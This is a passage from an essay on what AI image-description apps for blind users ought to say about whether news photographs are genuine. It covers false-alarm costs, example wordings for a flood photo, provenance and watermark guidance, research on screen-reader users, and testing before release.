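|---|---|---|
| Never mentions authenticity | 50 | 500 |
| Says "fake" whenever the detector flags a picture | 573 | 333 |
| Reports evidence whenever the detector flags a picture | 74 | 203 |

In both cases, reporting the evidence does much less harm than passing on the detector's verdict. When 5% of pictures are fake, though, saying nothing does even less, because most of the 237 reports would make users spend time on genuine pictures. In the table, a report about a fake is also assumed to prevent all of the fake's harm, which is optimistic if users ignore or misunderstand the report.

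A describer could not calculate these costs precisely. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that exact probabilities are unavailable in practice and that error costs are usually unknown. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* recommends using detection mainly to trigger closer review when no stronger record of a picture's origin survives. A newsroom can have a specialist do that review, but a blind person using an app at home usually has to do it alone.

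The harm a report does therefore depends on whether the user can check its contents. A list of visual flaws, such as the tangled tubes in the fake McConnell picture, may leave a blind listener as uncertain as before. A link to an agency's caption is easier to check. If such evidence reduced the harm from each report from 0.3 to 0.1, the total harm with 5% fakes would fall from 74 to about 27, and reporting would do less harm than not reporting.

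## What should a describer say about authenticity?

A describer should usually describe a news photograph without volunteering doubts about whether it is real, and report its evidence if the user asks. It should give a verdict only when the user can look up the evidence for it. No one appears to have tested these choices with blind people, in description apps or in general chatbots, so these recommendations are based on research about labels for AI-made images, guidance for tools that check where a file came from, and reasoning from examples.

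### One photograph under four policies

Suppose a river floods a town, and a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a city bus in brown water with two people on its roof. The newspaper posts it within the hour, naming the photographer and the town. The photograph and caption are accurate, but the water looks oddly smooth, and compression has smeared the lettering on the bus. A blind reader might hear the following.

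| Policy | What the user hears |
|---|---|
| Say nothing | "A city bus stands in brown water up to its windows. Two people are sitting on the roof." |
| Answer only when asked | The same description. If the user asks whether the picture is real: "I can't tell by looking. The newspaper names the photographer, so you could check its website for other pictures of the flood." |
| Report evidence without a verdict | The description, then: "The caption credits a newspaper photographer. I found no earlier copy, which is common for new pictures. This doesn't settle whether the picture is genuine." |
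| Give a verdict | The description, then: "This looks AI-generated. The water is too smooth and the lettering on the bus is garbled." |

A describer that says nothing about authenticity can't cause a false alarm, but it misses every fake, and the listener may take its silence to mean the image is real. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that if only AI-made images carry visual labels, a missing label is ambiguous. It also reports that an early brain response was larger when a face had a label, whether the label said that AI or a human had made the image. The participants were looking at faces, so this is only indirect evidence about spoken descriptions.

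An app's maker could remove much of the ambiguity with one sentence at setup, repeated whenever a user asks about authenticity: "This app describes pictures but doesn't check whether they are genuine." Users would then know that any checking is up to them. The maker would also have to instruct the underlying model not to comment on authenticity, and test that it doesn't.

If a describer discusses authenticity only when asked, false alarms reach only people who already wanted to know, and users decide whether the subject comes up. But they have to know there is something to ask. Das, Fiannaca and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 screen-reader users in spring 2023 for *From Provenance to Aberrations*, and nine of them didn't know what AI-generated images were. Far more people have heard of them now, but a blind reader still can't notice garbled lettering by chance and start to wonder whether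 an image is real.

This policy settles when the describer speaks, but the maker still has to choose between evidence and a verdict for the answer.

A describer that reports evidence avoids calling the flood photograph fake, although a nervous listener might still infer that the photograph is suspect. When a photograph really is fake, the user may have to work that out alone, and some won't. The user does get a photographer's name and a newspaper's website to look up, though checking them takes some time.

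Calling an image fake is the quickest answer and may be the only one that stops a hurried user from acting on a fake. In the example, though, it is a false alarm, and a blind user can't check the reasons given for it. Telling the user "This is a real photograph" about a fake is worse than saying nothing about authenticity, because it endorses the fake.

A describer can more easily justify reporting someone else's verdict than giving its own. "Snopes reports that AI made this picture" gives the user a quick answer and a page to read. A describer can also reasonably warn on weaker evidence when a picture comes with a request for money.

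### Three sentences that support different conclusions

"This looks AI-generated" is a judgement about the picture's appearance and gives no information about the file's history. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) uses the term "forensic detection" for methods that look for signs of AI in unmarked content. When the Commission published the code in June, it considered these methods too immature to meet the quality requirements of the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code may offer such detection, but they may restrict the results to verified experts.

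The code covers companies that make generative AI and the tools they provide for recognising their own output, so it doesn't tell an image describer what to say. But it would be odd for a company to withhold a specialised detector's results from the public because it considered them too unreliable, while letting its chatbot offer a less careful guess.

A describer that says "I found no earlier copy, which is common for new pictures" gives the user both a search result and a reason not to make too much of it. Without the second half, the sentence could easily sound like an accusation. Soon after an event, an empty search barely changes the chance that a picture is fake. It even slightly supports the caption on the flood photograph, because an old picture passed off as new would often have earlier copies online. The sentence would be more useful with a time, such as "A search at three o'clock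 found no earlier copy", so that the user knows when it might be worth searching again.

A describer needs to explain missing provenance data in a similar way. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) says that a file without signed records either came from a tool that doesn't conform to the standard or lost the records in handling, but it advises people to treat such files "cautiously". By mid-May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme. As long as most genuine photographs lack signed records, a describer that read the advice to be cautious aloud would cast doubt on nearly every picture in the news.

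The strongest of the three statements is "The file carries a watermark from an AI editing tool, which may mean only a small edit", because an ordinary photograph shouldn't contain such a watermark. The caveat about a small edit is still needed. Suppose that of 1,000 news pictures, ten show invented scenes and 40 are real photographs that somebody lightly edited with AI, and that half of each group carries a watermark. A perfect checker would find 25 watermarks, 20 of them in photographs of real events. A describer that called all 25 pictures "AI-generated" would mislead its users 80% of the time, even though the checker had made no mistake.

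People could also exploit this. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack in which someone uses an AI tool to make a tiny change to an authentic photograph. The tool correctly records that AI modified the picture. A simple checker then reports the picture as AI-generated or modified, which gives the attacker apparent proof that it is fake. In Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*, Young gives the example of rival fans who want to dismiss a picture of a real stadium crowd as fake. Editing one person in the corner would be enough.

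As a defence, Young and colleagues propose showing where the image was edited, next to a small copy of the original. A blind user would need the same information in words. If someone at the newspaper had brightened the flood photograph with AI and the signed record listed the change, the describer could say: "The file carries a watermark from an AI editing tool. Its signed record lists a change that the tool made to the sky, but no changes to the bus or the people." Without that record, the describer should say that it can't determine what the tool changed.

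### How much evidence to pass on

Young and colleagues would show the public less than the evidence policy suggests. They worked through 60 combinations of results from provenance data, watermarks and fingerprints (stored codes used to recognise copies of a file). Only 20 allowed high confidence that the file and its history were unchanged, even assuming that the company had created and signed the file on secure servers. The combinations aren't equally common, so this doesn't mean a third of files would pass. They recommend that makers of checking tools consider showing the public only high-confidence results and keep weaker signals for forensic investigators. They also recommend the standard from C2PA, which Microsoft helped found, as the default, but the concern about weak signals applies whichever standard is adopted.

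A describer that followed this advice would say nothing about the authenticity of most news photographs, which the study expects to lack such records until the standard is more common. Young and colleagues warn that as signed pictures become familiar, people may start to distrust unsigned ones, including footage of atrocities from residents who had no suitable camera. Checking tools might then need to say explicitly that they can't establish a picture's origin, rather than stay silent.

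A sensible compromise is for the describer to volunteer only strong results and give the rest when users ask. C2PA's user experience guidance recommends something similar for screens: a small icon first, then a short summary, then the full history, and finally a technical view for investigators. In speech, the describer could give the description first, followed by a sentence about any strong result, and users could ask "What else did you check?" to hear the rest.

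The same guidance tells designers to avoid definitive claims about authenticity. It warns that the label "Made with AI" doesn't show whether AI made all or part of a picture, and it discourages labels about AI editing that lack verifiable context about what changed. It also asks designers to distinguish details recorded by a camera from those entered by a person. If someone claims that a photograph is old, a current date recorded by the camera is much better evidence against that claim than one entered by a person, so a describer should distinguish the two.

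This guidance is for people who build displays for signed records. AFB's advice on AI-written alt text doesn't cover descriptions that question whether a picture is real, and no news agency appears to have published guidance on what describers should say about its photographs.

### What screen-reader users want to know

Most of the screen-reader users in the study by Das and colleagues wanted to be told when AI had made an image. They compared several descriptions of each AI-made picture and then wrote their own ideal version. Of the 27 pictures with a visible mark naming the AI tool, they mentioned the mark for 23, while the sighted people who made the pictures had originally mentioned it for only five.

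Part of this gap probably comes from the study's design. The participants had read descriptions by accessibility experts that always included the mark, and many used those as a starting point. The sighted creators also mentioned the mark more often after seeing the experts' versions, for 16 of the 27 pictures. But the interviews are also consistent with the gap. A few participants found the mark unnecessary, while others wanted it, partly to avoid misinformation and to follow what sighted people were talking about.

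They also wanted plain words. When a description of a painting of a robot ended with the AI model's name, one participant wondered whether it was the robot's name. Blind participants in the study by Ide and colleagues had similar complaints about YouTube's label, "sound or visuals were edited or digitally generated", which one called "legalese". Some participants in that study, including sighted ones, wanted to know how much of a post was made by AI and which part.

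Participants disagreed more about odd details such as fused fingers. Some were glad to hear about them, but one called such descriptions "useless verbosity". Another liked hearing that the hands in a picture were oddly shaped but objected when the description blamed the AI model, saying "to me, that's just opinion". When participants wrote their own descriptions, they included such details in three of them and never attributed them to AI.

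All of the pictures in the study were AI-made, so no description could wrongly call a real photograph fake. The participants said how they wanted to hear a known fact, which doesn't show that they would want a describer's guesses about a photograph from a flood. Das and colleagues suggest that alt text writers who suspect AI could add "possibly" before "AI-generated image" at the end. That may work for online art, where a mistake does little harm. It is a poor choice for a news photograph, because "possibly" applies to almost any picture and the listener can't tell how likely the suspicion is to be right or what it is based on.

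Their warning that the description may itself be AI-generated matters more for news. The wording has to make clear whether it is referring to the description or the photograph. AFB wants AI-written alt text to be labeled as such, and a participant in the study by Ide and colleagues mentioned that some programs already put "AI generated" at the end of automatic descriptions. A listener who hears "Two people on the roof of a bus, AI-generated" could conclude that AI made the photograph. This would have the same effect as a false alarm, even though the label was correct and no system had judged the picture. The wording "An AI system wrote this description" avoids the problem.

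The studies disagree about where to put information about authenticity. Das and colleagues recommend the end of the description, where listeners can easily skip it. Several blind participants in the other study wanted it at the start, but one gave a reason that applies only to video, that the sound drowns out the screen reader. A sighted participant preferred to hear it afterwards because an early label would bias people. The end seems better for a still news photograph because listeners hear what the picture shows before any doubts about it, though those who stop listening early will miss the information.

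### The objection that silence is paternalistic

A sighted reader may see the smeared lettering on the bus, suspect the picture is fake and decide not to share it. If a describer detects the same lettering but leaves it out of the description, supposedly for the blind user's own good, that user lacks information that sighted people have. One participant in the study by Das and colleagues said, "Whatever's in the visual image should be in the alt text." Sighted people often misjudge such clues, but that doesn't justify leaving them out, because blind people can reasonably ask for the same freedom to make mistakes.

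The objection is a convincing argument for describing oddities, but not for declaring the picture fake. "The lettering on the front of the bus is unreadable" describes something in the picture and stays true if the photograph turns out to be genuine, whereas "This looks AI-generated" would then be wrong. The description of the lettering also gives the blind user roughly what a sighted reader has, a detail to interpret, while the claim about AI adds an interpretation that the sighted reader didn't get from the picture.

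In practice, describing odd details is harder to separate from judging authenticity. A describer has to choose which details to mention, so a listener may reasonably assume that it mentioned garbled lettering for a reason. Three oddities in a row would suggest a forgery even if the describer never used the word. The model may also have invented an oddity. A blind user who doesn't know that AI images often contain garbled text may learn nothing from hearing about it, while a sighted reader may have seen many examples.

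In most cases, a describer could mention an oddity only if a sighted person would probably notice it at normal size, and give it no more emphasis than the rest of the scene. If the user asks whether unreadable lettering in an image means anything, the describer could answer, "AI images often have unreadable lettering, but so do photographs that a website has compressed." This gives the user the background knowledge that a sighted reader might have, including the innocent explanation.

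Users who want to hear every suspicion that a photograph is fake could turn on a setting for it. AFB already recommends offering a similar choice between short and detailed descriptions. The setting should show how often the describer wrongly flags genuine photographs, because users need that number to make an informed choice. The maker can only get it by testing the app.

### Checks before release

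The most important test is to give the finished app genuine, correctly captioned photographs of conflicts and disasters and count the false alarms, including wrong places and dates. The photographs should come from agencies or photographers who can supply the original files, and many should be newer than the model's training data. If the app flags none of 300, its false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. Testers should ask the app simply to describe each photograph and, in a separate conversation, ask whether it is real, because the two requests test different risks.

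The test also needs fakes, so that the maker can count how many the app misses.

A describer's maker should run each photograph through the app in several forms: the original file, a small compressed copy, a screenshot of a social media post and a picture of a screen taken with a phone. The European Commission's code lists similar changes for companies that test their own watermarks and other marks, mainly to check whether a mark survives. The maker should also look for photographs that the app accepts in their original form but flags in a screenshot. The four versions count as one photograph in the overall rate.

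Tests also need repeated runs. If the app wrongly flags a photograph as fake in one run out of ten on average, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the error. Five runs have a 41% chance of catching it (1 − 0.9⁵), and 22 runs have a 90% chance. A maker could run the full set five times, then run the most important photographs more often. The maker should also rerun the tests whenever the underlying model changes. The code also expects its signatories to test in realistic conditions, both before release and regularly afterwards.

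Finding out what listeners understand requires asking them as well as counting errors. Under the code, a checking tool is effective only if people can access and understand its results, and the code suggests studies with panels of users. For a describer, the panel should consist of blind and low-vision people using their own screen readers. After hearing the sentence about the watermark, they could say whether a camera took the picture and whether the flood happened. If many say it didn't happen, the wording has failed, even though every word was accurate. If a sentence confuses one listener in ten, a panel of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one person who misunderstands it.

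Finally, the maker needs a way to take back a wrong flag. AFB wants users to be able to report errors in AI-written alt text, but someone who hears a real photograph called fake may never suspect a mistake, so photographers and newsrooms should be able to report errors too. Reaching the people who heard the flag is harder, because the app would need some record of the descriptions it gave them, and keeping their pictures on a server would threaten their privacy.

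One solution would be to store the record on the user's phone. Whenever the app flagged a picture, it could save the date, the sentence it spoke and a fingerprint of the image that still matches after ordinary compression. The maker would publish the fingerprints of photographs the app had wrongly flagged, and each phone would check them against its own records. If one matched, the screen reader could say, "On Tuesday this app told you that a photograph of a flooded bus looked AI-generated. That was wrong. The newspaper has confirmed that its photographer took the picture."
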